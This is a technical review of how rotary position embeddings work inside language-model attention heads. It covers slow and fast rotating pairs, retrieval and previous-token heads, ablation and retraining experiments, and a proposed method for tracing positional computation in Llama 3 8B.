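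Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values carry rich semantic content, but the review scores suggest more general damage to the model. Guessing whether each review was positive or negative would be right about half the time, so a score of 1.8 per cent means the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. Llama's output on the reviews also became very repetitive. General damage would hurt long and difficult prompts more than short factual questions, even if the large values only maintained the sink.

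The control is also weak because replacing the smallest values changes the vectors far less than replacing the largest does. A fairer control would make an equally large change elsewhere, ideally in the fast pairs. The experiment shows that the large values matter, but not which of the three functions they serve.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed RoPE from trained models and briefly retrained them without it. The retrained models matched the originals on texts of ordinary length and retrieved information better from longer ones. A later, informal test compared Llama 2 7B with its retrained version. The number of massive coordinates fell by 39 per cent in the queries but by only 11 per cent in the keys, which means many of them remained without the rotation.

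The retrained model relied much less on the massive coordinates. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.3 to about 1,500 in the original model and from 1.5 to 23 in the retrained one. Replacing only the largest coordinate in each head reduced the original model's success at finding a passkey from 100 per cent to 0, while the retrained model's stayed at 60 per cent. The passkey result comes from 20 prompts and a single pair of models.

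This shows that a model can find a passkey without depending on the large values, but they may still have been involved in matching content in the original model. Once the rotation is gone, every coordinate is equally stable over distance, so retraining can spread content matching over all of them. The result is consistent with models favouring slow pairs because they are stable, but also with the large values mainly serving to manage the effects of rotation.

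### Retrieval heads

The best evidence for content matching comes from retrieval heads, which copy a needed item from far back in the text. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Cengizhan Bayram hid a random five-character code in a long passage from a book and asked the model to repeat it. He located the heads that attended to the code, set some of their query coordinates to zero and counted correct answers. These are the results for OLMo-2 7B on texts of 4,096 tokens, with 30 heads changed at once.

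| Coordinates set to zero, out of 128 per head | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16 fastest | 100% |
| 16 with the largest query weights | 100% |
| 16 slowest | 88.5% |
| 32 at random | 98% |
| 32 slowest | 17.5% |

Zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates in other heads of the same layers did no harm, and zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9 per cent. These controls are much stronger than those of Jin and colleagues. The coordinates with the largest query weights were dispensable, so judging importance by size can be misleading, although large weights and long query vectors are not quite the same.

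The result also helps separate the three jobs. OLMo-2 has the same rotary speeds as Llama 3 8B, so its 16 slowest pairs (32 coordinates) turn by at most 0.22 radians over 4,096 tokens, which is too little to lower distant logits much. The sink job doesn't explain the result well either. A pair that only serves the sink changes the logits of all ordinary tokens equally, including the hidden code. Removing it would reduce attention to BOS without changing the gap between the code's logits and those of the rest of the passage, so the head should attend to the code at least as much as before. Since recall collapsed, the slow pairs probably help distinguish the code from other text.

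The effect goes in the same direction in Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral, though it is less clean in some of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates lowered recall to 31 per cent but also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10 per cent. Bayram did not run this experiment on Llama, but he reports that Chiang and Yogatama (2025) found that masking slow coordinates in the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced its accuracy on questions about long texts, while masking fast ones did not.

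*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the same property to save computation. Its method uses only the slow pairs to choose which tokens a retrieval head should consider.

Slow pairs still depend on position even in such heads. Methods that stretch a model to longer texts leave the fast pairs almost unchanged and slow down the slowest ones, halving their speed if the text is to be twice as long. Gelberg and colleagues found that this barely altered the average attention of positional heads. In a head that matches content, it shifted attention between the tokens of a distant target. They argue that the shift grows with distance because the change in speed adds up with every token in between.

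## Experiments that control which speeds a head can use

Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring queries and keys in trained models, or from disabling some of their coordinates. Another way to separate position from content is to rearrange the text and see which one a head's attention follows. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues did this in five small language models in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025). They also trained tiny models whose single head had only one or two rotation speeds.

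### Positional and symbolic behaviour

A head acts positionally on a text if shuffling all the keys before the final query leaves the logit at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically, the paper's term for matching by content, if each key keeps its logit when it moves. A head without rotation always acts symbolically, because its logits don't depend on position. A head whose keys are all identical always acts positionally, like the previous-token head in Theorem 5.3. The query's own key stays in place during the shuffle, so the definitions don't cover diagonal heads.

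If a head did both at once, its logits would depend neither on the position nor on the key. They would all be equal, and the head would spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Urrutia and colleagues extend this to heads that only come close. Let D_pos be the average squared change in a position's logit when a randomly chosen key takes that position, and D_sym the average squared change in a key's logit when the key moves to a random position. Then

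variance of the logits ≤ D_pos + D_sym

The proof bounds the difference between two keys' logits by splitting it into two changes. For example, to compare key 5 at position 5 with key 9 at position 9, we first replace key 5 with key 9 at position 5, which is the kind of change D_pos measures. We then move key 9 to position 9, which is the kind of change D_sym measures. If both changes in the logit are small on average, the two original logits must also be close on average.

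In a long text, though, nearly constant logits don't guarantee nearly uniform attention. For example, a purely positional head might read 6,000 earlier tokens and give the previous token a logit 13 higher than the others, which are all equal. It would put almost 99 per cent of its weight on the previous token. Yet the variance of its logits would be only 13²/6,000, or about 0.03, because 5,999 of them are identical. D_pos would be zero, and D_sym would be about 0.06 because a random move seldom involves the previous token's place. The inequality is correct, but it rules out such a sharp head only when both measures are exactly zero.

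### Swapping lines in a list of names and colours

To score real heads, Urrutia and colleagues wrote prompts with 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's colour. They measured attention from the last token of the prompt. They then chose nine evenly spaced lines and swapped them two at a time.

For lines in places i and j, let (dᵢ, dⱼ) be the average attention weights on the two places before the swap, and (dᵢ′, dⱼ′) the averages on the same two places afterwards. The scores for that swap are

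positional score = cosine between (dᵢ′, dⱼ′) and (dᵢ, dⱼ)

symbolic score = cosine between (dᵢ′, dⱼ′) and (dⱼ, dᵢ)

A head's overall scores are averages over the swaps, with more weight on swaps between lines that received very different amounts of attention.

If the two places have average weights of 0.008 and 0.002 and the swap changes neither, the positional score is 1. The symbolic score is still 0.47, because the weights are all positive and their cosine can't be negative. With weights of 0.006 and 0.005, the symbolic score would be 0.98. A high score on both therefore means the places received about equal attention before the swap.

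The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 (0.5B and 1.5B) and Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B). In Gemma 2 2B, the early heads had high positional scores and the late heads tended to be symbolic. These labels also depended on which line of the list the question concerned. Symbolic scores dominated for the first line, and positional scores gradually overtook them as the line in question moved towards the end.

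Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotating pair separately, using the attention weights that its logits would produce alone. Slow pairs scored as symbolic and moderately fast pairs as positional. In some heads the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which they interpret as uniform attention. In one Gemma head in the middle of the model, the pairs combine to give fairly high scores on both measures. Most of that head's key length is in the slowest pairs, with some spread over the intermediate ones.

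The result for slow pairs follows partly from arithmetic. If every word and line break is one token, a line has about 6 tokens and the list about 1,500. A pair that turns at 0.0002 radians per token rotates by only 0.3 radians over the whole list. It can hardly respond to position, so any variation in its attention must come from the keys, even if the pair only serves an attention sink. The result for the moderately fast pairs is more informative, because a pair that turns noticeably between lines could still have carried content through the lengths and angles of its keys, but mostly didn't in these heads.

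### Why the test can miss a previous-token head

The fastest pairs seem to do nothing useful in this experiment, but Cheng and colleagues found that previous-token heads in Llama and Qwen lose most of their pattern when some fast pairs stop rotating. The two results probably don't conflict. Urrutia and colleagues don't discuss patterns one token wide, so what follows is inferred from how they built the scores.

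Averaging over a line removes most of a fast wave. At 1 radian per token, six tokens cover 95 per cent of a full turn, so the peaks and troughs within a line nearly cancel, and about 5 per cent of the wave's variation remains in the averages. At 0.5 radians per token, 67 per cent remains, and at 0.1 radians, 98 per cent remains. The fastest pairs would therefore give every line about the same average attention and score high on both measures, even if their attention varied strongly from one token to the next.

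The token before the last one is also outside the lines that change places, in the unfinished answer at the end of the prompt ("Alice likes the color"). A sharp previous-token head would put nearly all its attention weight on that token, so its scores would describe only the small remainder spread over the list. Scoring the pairs one at a time is also a limitation, because a previous-token head gets its single peak from several fast pairs that agree at offset 1, and no pair has such a peak alone.

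So the experiment is a reasonable test of how heads find one line among many, but it has little bearing on whether the fastest pairs can pick out a neighbouring token. A fairer test would swap individual tokens close to the query and compare the weights token by token.

### Small models with a single speed

Altering a trained head shows what it learned to depend on. Urrutia and colleagues fixed the speeds before training, so they could also test what a head can learn. Their models had one layer, one head and one rotating pair, and read 32 tokens of context followed by a query.

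Urrutia and colleagues used two tasks. In the index task, the query is a number and the model has to return the symbol at that position in the context. In the retrieval task, each symbol in the context has a number attached, and the model has to return the number for the symbol in the query. They prove that a head acting symbolically can't solve the index task, and that a simple head acting positionally can't solve the retrieval task. They then trained a separate model at each of ten speeds, from 0 to 0.19 radians per token, for 100 passes over 40,960 examples.

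Models with the slowest rotation did badly on the index task and well on retrieval, and faster rotation reversed this. In the trained index models, the keys all pointed in a single direction, while the queries pointed at a different angle for each requested position. The positional heads described earlier have the same arrangement, except that here the offset depends on the query.

Slow rotation fails because the previous token and its neighbours get almost the same logit. At 0.00095 radians per token, the slowest non-zero speed, the gap between their logits is ten thousand times smaller than at 0.095 radians per token, the middle of the tested range.

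A pair that rotates faster than about 0.2 radians per token completes more than one turn within the 32 positions, which causes position aliasing. The experiment tests speeds only up to this limit. The fastest matches pair 24 in Gemma 7B and pair 9 in Llama 3 8B, so the experiment includes none of the speeds that best separate adjacent tokens. Testing a single pair at 1 radian per token would not have represented real heads fairly either, because they can use other pairs to suppress the aliasing.

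Accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the context. On the index task, models that rotated too slowly did worst when the answer was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position was U-shaped. On the retrieval task, models that rotated too fast did best when the answer was in the middle.

The U shape arises because a position in the middle has near neighbours on both sides that take some of the weight, while a position at the end has them on only one side. If the logit is the cosine of the angle from the peak, and the pair makes half a turn over 32 positions, the requested position gets about 6.5 per cent of the weight when it is at either end and 4.3 per cent when it is in the middle.

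Because those weights are small, the proof that one positional head solves the index task has a gap. The model outputs the symbol with the most total weight, but the proof doesn't account for symbols that occur more than once. Two copies of another symbol next to the requested position would together outweigh the correct symbol. The theorem can't be repaired with the vectors given, but longer queries and keys would fix it by sharpening the peak.

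A last task needs both kinds of information. The query symbol occurs at least twice in the context with different numbers, and the model has to return the number attached to its latest occurrence. One speed wasn't enough for this. A model with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair could solve it, provided the rotation wasn't too fast. In the construction that Urrutia and colleagues give, the logit of a key at position k, seen from a query at position n, is

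logit = match(query symbol, key symbol) + cos(g·(n − k))

The match term gives all copies of the right symbol the same high score, and the cosine breaks the tie in favour of the nearest one. The rotation has to be slow enough that a nearby wrong symbol never scores higher than a distant right one. With 16 symbols evenly spaced around a circle and 33 tokens, the proof requires g to be below about 0.012 radians per token. The head can use a slow pair for position here because it has to prefer the later of two matches, not find an exact offset.

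### Training Gemma 2B with fewer rotating pairs

Barbero and colleagues restricted the available speeds in a much larger model, Gemma 2B. They trained versions from scratch on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers, using a context of 8,000 tokens. The versions differed in which pairs rotated. Pairs that did not rotate stayed in the model and could still match content.

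Their main proposal, p-RoPE, rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs, so p = 1 is ordinary RoPE and p = 0 is NoPE. The researchers also tried the reverse of 0.75-RoPE, leaving the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated instead of the slowest quarter. These are the perplexities on held-out text (lower is better), with speeds calculated for 128 pairs.

| Pairs that rotate | Their speeds (radians per token) | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
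|---|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | none | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All (RoPE, base 10,000) | 1 to 0.00011 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All (RoPE, base 500,000) | 1 to 0.0000022 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest three quarters (0.75-RoPE) | 1 to 0.0011 | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 0.1 to 0.00011 | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest quarter (0.25-RoPE) | 1 to 0.11 | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of pairs from rotating gave the best result on both datasets. Barbero and colleagues had expected this, because a pair without rotation can match content at any distance, whereas Theorem 6.1 suggests that a rotating pair eventually fails. The improvement is only about half a per cent on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2, and the table has no margins of error. The researchers also expected the main benefit to appear in texts longer than 8,000 tokens, which they lacked the resources to test.

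More surprisingly, the model that doesn't rotate the fastest quarter of its pairs has a perplexity of 4.459 on Wikipedia, slightly better than the 4.463 of ordinary RoPE, even though its fastest rotating pair turns at only 0.1 radians per token. On FlanV2 its perplexity is a little worse, at 6.468 compared with 6.443. That increase is about an eighth of the increase from removing rotation altogether.

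A sharp previous-token head in this model would need unusually long queries and keys. At 0.1 radians per token, a lead of 5 over the neighbouring tokens requires a strength of about 1,000, roughly ten times the upper bounds on the logits of the previous-token head in Gemma 7B's first layer. The model either learned such long queries and keys or found another solution. It could have combined several layers, since even the NoPE model must get some information about word order from the causal mask, or relied on less sharp heads that attend to several recent tokens at once.

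Barbero and colleagues report only perplexity for these models, which doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it could also miss a weakness that affects only some of them, such as completing a phrase from earlier in the text. The experiment does show that a model of this size can predict ordinary text about equally well without the fastest rotations. Previous-token heads in a model trained with those rotations may still depend on them. Searching the altered model for previous-token heads, and testing it on repeated random sequences, would show whether it had learned a substitute for the fastest rotations.

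The table also suggests that the medium speeds matter more than either extreme. Pairs 33 to 96, which turn at between 0.1 and 0.001 radians per token, rotate in both versions that keep three quarters of the pairs, and both versions do about as well as ordinary RoPE. These pairs don't rotate in 0.25-RoPE, which does clearly worse.

Gemma 4's setting of 25 per cent did worst among the partly rotated versions here, though the layers where Gemma 4 doesn't use that setting may supply the missing speeds.

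A model can also rotate only part of each head without following p-RoPE. Phi-1 rotates half of each head but spreads the speeds over nearly the full range, so it still has slow rotating pairs. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning the speeds during training, instead of fixing them beforehand, improves language modelling.

### Stopping slow rotation after training

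In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) applied p-RoPE to models already trained with full RoPE. They stopped rotating the slowest pairs in every head and measured perplexity on Wikipedia texts of 4,096 tokens. The figures in brackets below, calculated from each model's RoPE base, are the number of radians the fastest of the stopped pairs would normally turn over 4,096 tokens.

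| Model | Unaltered | Slowest 10% stopped | Slowest 25% stopped | Slowest half stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 (1.0) | 81.66 (4.1) | over 100 (41) |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.54 | 2.58 (1.1) | over 100 (4.1) | over 100 (41) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.29 | 2.29 (0.03) | 2.29 (0.2) | 84.50 (5.8) |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.22 | 6.22 (0.02) | 6.22 (0.1) | 7.46 (4.1) |
| Phi-3 Small | 2.84 | 46.11 (0.02) | 46.36 (0.1) | over 100 (4.1) |

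The damage from stopping a pair's rotation depends largely on the angle it would have turned. Stopping pairs that would have turned by a small fraction of a radian does no measurable harm to Llama 3 or Qwen3, but stopping pairs that would have turned by 4 radians or more badly harms most models. Gemma 2B learned to do without rotation in the slowest quarter of its pairs when Barbero and colleagues trained it that way, but removing that rotation from a Gemma model already trained with it damages the model.

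Phi-3 is the exception, with perplexity rising from 2.84 to 46 when the slow pairs were stopped. Oka and colleagues suggest that the model makes effective use of slow rotation, perhaps because of its block-sparse attention, in which some layers skip parts of the text. This is hard to believe because the stopped pairs would have turned by at most 0.02 radians. That can change a pair's contribution to a logit by only about 2 per cent of its amplitude, which shouldn't cause such a large rise. A difference in how the software applied the change to this model seems more likely.

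Oka and colleagues conclude that the slowest pairs in Llama and Gemma might not contribute to performance. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the rotation of these pairs doesn't contribute much. When Bayram set the slowest coordinates of retrieval heads to zero, which removes their content as well as their rotation, recall collapsed.

Oka and colleagues also trained small models with 64 pairs per head on Wikipedia text, varying the base and the training length, and stopped some of the pairs after training. In a model with a base of 500,000 and a training length of 512 tokens, stopping the slower half left perplexity at 19.35, but stopping all except the fastest quarter raised it to 34.46. The difference comes from pairs 17 to 32, which turn at between 0.04 and 0.002 radians per token. This is further evidence that medium speeds matter, although here the model had already learned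 to use them.

In the same models, longer training texts shifted the long slow pairs towards slower speeds, and a larger base shifted them to earlier places in the list. The bands were absent after the first pass over the training data, present by the sixth, and stayed in place afterwards. To explain this, Oka and colleagues find that cos(g·m) varies most as m runs from 0 to the training length L when the speed g is about 3.66/L radians per token, or a little over half a turn across the text.

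This predicts the place in the list fairly well. In Gemma, for example, the prediction is 107 and the observed average is about 117. But the speeds fall so steeply along the list that an error of ten places changes the speed by a factor of about two. In Qwen3, the prediction is 43 and the observed average is 51, which changes the speed by a factor of more than five. The explanation is also weaker than the proof the paper claims. The variance is 0.54 at the best speed and close to 0.50 for every much faster pair. A preference this slight doesn't explain why training would make the slow pairs long and leave most of the fast ones short.

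### Frequency Entropy

Studies of rotation speed seem to disagree about which pairs matter. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tries to reconcile them with a measure that treats each pair separately. 岡, 花房 and colleagues (2026), in *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明*, give a shorter account in Japanese. (The lead author, Yui Oka, also led the study of frequency bands.)

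The method takes one pair in one head and records the length of its query part at every token in a text of 4,096 tokens. A Fourier transform then splits this series into frequencies. If pₖ is the share of the power at frequency k, out of K frequencies, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ K

The measure is close to 0 if nearly all the power is at one frequency and 1 if the power is spread evenly. The researchers calculate it in two ways. SpectrumFE uses overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens and is low for pairs whose length stays steady, such as the long slow bands. SequenceFE uses the whole text, leaves out the constant part, and is low for pairs whose length rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

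These frequencies differ from rotation speeds because rotating an arrow doesn't change its length. A pair can turn at 1 radian per token and still produce a flat series. In Llama 4, which uses RoPE in only some layers, the rhythmic pairs appear only in those layers. RoPE must therefore be involved, but not simply by turning the arrows.

The pattern might come from how the analysis paired Llama 4's coordinates. Software packages pair coordinates differently, and if the analysis combined coordinates from two different pairs after rotation, their joint length would oscillate even though each pair's own length didn't. The researchers found no rhythmic pairs in Gemma 2, which is consistent with this explanation. This is only a guess, but checking the unrotated queries would settle it.

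To find out which pairs matter, 岡 and colleagues multiplied the queries and keys of selected pairs by a factor between 0 and 1 while running Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They report that damping the steady pairs (SpectrumFE below 0.2) raised perplexity, damping pairs with SpectrumFE above 0.4 made almost no difference, and damping the rhythmic pairs (SequenceFE below 0.6) slightly lowered it. They conclude that the steady pairs are essential and the rhythmic pairs are redundant. However, they assign these thresholds to the opposite measures when describing the set-up, and the conclusion depends on which version is right.

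They also shrank both supposedly redundant groups to a tenth of their length, which leaves 1 per cent of their contribution to the logits, and gave the models three standard tests. Llama 3's scores on all three were unchanged to two decimal places. The Japanese paper doesn't state how many pairs the thresholds selected, so the change may have affected very few. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3 scored only 34 per cent before the change, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall.

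The proposed reconciliation is that the essential bands lie in different pairs in different layers. A study of one layer may find them among the slow pairs while a study of another finds them elsewhere, so a general division into fast and slow will give inconsistent results. This is plausible for claims based on which pairs have long queries and keys. It doesn't bear directly on previous-token heads, because the researchers didn't select heads by what they attend to, and their measure ignores the angle between query and key that determines the preferred offset.

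Some of the disagreement also arises because the experiments changed different things. 岡 and colleagues cite Barbero and colleagues as finding the slow pairs unnecessary, and contrast this with work in which slow pairs help over long distances. But 0.75-RoPE keeps the slow pairs and removes only their rotation, so it is compatible with Chiang and Yogatama's finding that retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B need their slow coordinates.

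## Finding positional computation in Llama-class models

None of the studies so far traces a previous-token head from its attention pattern to the rotary pairs that produce the pattern, and then to the induction that depends on the head. A search in Llama 3 8B could do this in four steps. Researchers have published the first step, and the other three extend or combine published methods.

| Step | Published so far | Still to do |
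|---|---|---|
| Rank heads by average weight at offset 1 on random tokens | Cheng and colleagues and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, in Llama 3 8B | Nothing |
| Split the logits at offsets 0, 1 and 2 by pair | Cheng and colleagues, as plots of Qwen2.5 heads | Calculate each pair's share of the lead in Llama |
| Compare the query-key angle in each strong pair with one step of rotation | Jonasson, for the fastest pair in Phi-1 | Check all the strong pairs, in Llama |
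| Unrotate chosen pairs in one head, then measure attention and induction | Cheng and colleagues measured attention; *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* measured induction after changing every pair | Take both measurements after changing chosen pairs |

### Ranking the heads

The ranking requires only random sequences and the model's attention weights. The sequences should all have the same length, and the averages should exclude the first four positions, as Cheng and colleagues' averages did.

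Head 27 in layer 15 is the strongest candidate outside the first layer. Its average weight on offset 1 is 0.701 on Cheng and colleagues' random tokens and 0.65 on the repeated random sequences in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. These values agree well, given that the two studies used different versions of the model and different texts.

A head with a high average weight on the previous token may favour recent text in general, as when it puts 0.3 of its weight on each of offsets 0, 1 and 2. The ranking should therefore also include the weights at neighbouring offsets.

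Random tokens don't rule out every form of content matching either. An earlier head could copy each token's identity into the position after it, and a later head could then attend to the token with that identity. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sequence rarely contains a second copy of any given token, and the later head would put nearly all its weight on offset 1 without using rotation. A sequence of 1,000 tokens drawn from only 20 different ones would distinguish this head from a positional one. Each token would occur about 50 times, so the matching head would give the previous token only about 2 per cent of its weight, while a positional head would be unaffected.

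The ranking also misses heads that attend to the previous token only under certain conditions, like Gemma's apostrophe head. Finding them requires running the model on ordinary text and recording the highest attention weights at offset 1 as well as the average.

### Splitting the logit by pair

The next step is to calculate each pair's contribution to the logit at offsets 0, 1 and 2, then subtract the contribution at offset 0, and separately the one at offset 2, from the contribution at offset 1. Summing each difference over all pairs gives the previous token's lead over each of its two neighbours. This also removes anything a pair adds equally to all three logits, which would not affect the softmax.

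In an idealised Llama 3 head, where all 64 pairs have equal strength and the best phases for offset 1, the pairs would contribute to the lead as follows.

| Pair | One step of rotation (radians) | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 5% |
| 7 to 64 | 0.29 or less | 9% |

Six pairs supply about nine tenths of the lead. A real head could distribute strength across its pairs very differently, but a slow pair would need to be very strong to contribute as much as one of these six.

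If a slow pair appears to supply much of the lead over offset 0, the cause is probably token content. Pair 43 turns by only 0.00018 radians per token, so it would need a strength of about 5,500 to change the logit by 1 through rotation. A difference in keys could produce that change much more easily, because at offset 0 the query and key come from the same token, and a head can learn to give such matches a low score. The lead over offset 2 is a better measure of rotation's effect, since on random tokens the content at offsets 1 and 2 is equally unrelated to the query's token.

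Three offsets don't show everything a pair does. Medium pairs may matter more at offsets prone to position aliasing, such as 7 and 45 for the fastest pair, so the calculation should include some of those too. It should keep the individual leads as well as their average.

### Why one weight matrix is not enough

It would be simpler to multiply a head's query and key weights together and study the resulting matrix. Without rotation, this works. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of two tokens, the logit before scaling is

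xᵢᵀ M xⱼ, where M = W_qᵀ W_k

The same matrix M applies wherever the tokens stand. With RoPE, the matrix depends on the offset:

M(Δ) = Σ [Cₚ cos(gₚ·Δ) + Sₚ sin(gₚ·Δ)]

Each pair now has two fixed matrices, Cₚ and Sₚ. *Full Attention Strikes Back* writes the logit as the same sum of cosine and sine terms. At offset 0 every sine is zero, so the usual product M equals M(0) and describes only how the head would score a key at the query's own position.

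This matters a great deal for a previous-token head. In the ideal construction, a pair contributes

A cos(g·(Δ − 1)) = A cos g · cos(g·Δ) + A sin g · sin(g·Δ)

For the fastest pair, the cosine coefficient is 0.54A and the sine coefficient is 0.84A. M contains only the cosine term, which peaks at offset 0, so a previous-token head would look like a diagonal head.

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li Hengyu demonstrated the problem in small two-layer models by penalising asymmetry in M during training until the matrix was almost perfectly symmetric. Without positional information from elsewhere, a symmetric M gives the same logit when two tokens swap roles, so it can't distinguish "before" from "after". But the models with RoPE could get the direction from the sine terms, so they still learned previous-token heads, and their logits varied with offset in the same way as in unconstrained models.

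### Checking the angles

One can check the phases by averaging the queries and the keys in each strong pair before rotation, then measuring the angle between the two averages. In the ideal head, the key leads the query by one step, so the six angles should match those in the table above. An angle of zero in every pair would indicate a diagonal head.

The averages mean little if the individual arrows point in many directions. A simple check is to divide the length of the average arrow by the average length of the arrows. A result near 1 means that nearly all the arrows point the same way.

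An error of 0.3 radians moves the peak by 0.3 tokens in pair 1 but by nearly three in pair 12, because pair 12 rotates more slowly. A random angle also has about a 10 per cent chance of falling within 0.3 radians of its target, so a search through 64 pairs would produce about six matches by luck. Agreement in all six of the fastest pairs would be much stronger evidence, especially if those pairs supply most of the lead.

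A head can also fail this test and still attend to the previous token. For example, the sum

−cos(Δ) + 3.3 cos(Δ/2)

equals 2.30 at offset 0, 2.36 at offset 1 and 2.20 at offset 2. It peaks at offset 1 even though the arrows are exactly opposed in the first pair and exactly aligned in the second. This is inefficient, since the same strengths with ideal phases would give about 15 times the lead, but training can find such solutions. When Li Hengyu suppressed the sine terms in his small models, they took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction and still formed a previous-token head, using cosine terms alone.

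### Unrotating pairs and measuring induction

The last step tests whether the head depends on the pairs that the earlier steps identified. In the idealised Llama head, leaving pair 1 unrotated would remove a third of the lead, and leaving pairs 1 to 3 unrotated would remove 70 per cent. Leaving single pairs and then small groups unrotated would show which ones matter in a real head. Doing the same to medium pairs that change the logits by a similar total amount would be a fair control.

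Attention weights alone can hide the effect. If a head's lead in logits falls by a third, from 15 to 10, in a text of 100 tokens, the weight on the previous token still stays above 99 per cent.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* provides the most direct published evidence on induction. In it, Li Hengyu removed the rotational phase (the sine terms of every pair) from one head at a time. For each model, the table shows the head where this affected the loss, or prediction error, the most. Layers and heads are numbered from 1. The last column converts the losses into the typical probability of the correct token.

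| Model | Head | Rank at offset 1 | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Layer 6, head 3 | 1st of 384 | 0.52 → 2.24 | 59% → 11% |
| Pythia 1.4B | Layer 2, head 12 | 1st of 384 | 0.56 → 1.11 | 57% → 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 15, head 27 | 2nd of 1,024 | 0.30 → 0.91 | 74% → 40% |

These figures show that the change seriously impairs induction but does not remove it completely, so the word "eliminates" in the paper's abstract is too strong. The effect is also concentrated in a few heads. Between 92 and 99 per cent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01, and the other heads with more than half their weight on offset 1 had almost no effect.

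Llama's highest-ranked previous-token head is one of these. Li Hengyu's explanation is that the head is in the first layer, too early to feed induction. But residual connections carry its output to later layers, so its position alone doesn't rule out a role in induction. Another head may supply the same information when this one is altered. Altering several previous-token heads together would test for this.

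The Llama head in the table is the same layer 15 head that lost most of its weight on the previous token when Cheng and colleagues left six fast pairs unrotated. Together, the two results make it likely that induction in Llama depends on this head's fast pairs. They don't prove it, because Cheng and colleagues didn't measure induction, and the experiment in the table changed every pair. Removing the sine terms may also redirect attention to the current token, which could do additional harm.

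No published experiment seems to have changed particular pairs in a previous-token head and then measured induction. The nearest equivalent is Chiang and Yogatama's work on retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*.

Unrotating pairs in the layer 15 head and repeating Li Hengyu's test would fill the gap. An investigator could find which later heads are affected by comparing what the previous-token head writes with what each induction head's keys read. When Li Hengyu did this for three induction heads in Pythia 410M, the previous-token head in the table had the largest overlap with each of them among up to 176 earlier heads.

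### Choosing a test of induction

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied induction heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and their results show that the choice of test matters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. A model doing induction should predict the word that followed it the first time. They disabled the heads with the highest induction scores and averaged the results over 5,000 orderings. These are the probabilities of the correct next word in the instruction-tuned models.

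| Heads disabled | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00065 | 0.0430 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 0.00060 | 0.0142 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |
| 300 | 0.00059 | 0.0149 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

Picking one of the 500 words at random would give 0.002, so Llama hardly does induction on this test even with all but one of its heads working. The test therefore could not detect damage to a Llama previous-token head. Llama did better with a prompt containing ten lists of 14 letters, most of which were followed by a copy. On that prompt, disabling highly scored heads hurt its recall more than disabling random ones. A search in Llama should therefore use long repeated passages or several examples.

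Bajaj and colleagues define a head's induction score as the average weight it puts on the token after the previous copy. In Llama Instruct the scores average 0.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, which would mean that almost every head puts about a third of its attention on that token. That is hard to believe, so the calculation may have differed from the definition. The ranking still seems informative, because disabling random heads usually had the opposite effect from disabling highly scored ones.

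### Practical traps

Because Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention, the head in layer 15 shares its keys with heads 25, 26 and 28. Changing the stored keys would alter all four heads, so an experiment on one head must give that head its own copy of the keys. Sharing keys also means the four heads aren't independent evidence about key phases.

The layout of coordinates can cause a less visible error. *FASA* (2026) describes RoPE as rotating neighbouring coordinates together, while *RoSA* (2025) describes it as pairing coordinates from the two halves of the vector. In a head with 128 coordinates, pair 1 is coordinates 1 and 2 in the first layout but 1 and 65 in the second. Meta's original Llama weights pair neighbouring coordinates, while the versions for Hugging Face's software reorder the weights and pair coordinates from opposite halves.

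Assuming the wrong layout pairs coordinates that rotate at different speeds, which makes the pairs' lengths and angles meaningless. An investigator can catch this error by rebuilding the logits from the separate pairs and comparing them with the model's own. The comparison must include nonzero offsets, because rotation cancels at offset 0 and every layout gives the right answer there. Li Hengyu checked the full scores this way. Bayram, in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, calculated each coordinate's speed and sorted by that rather than by its index.

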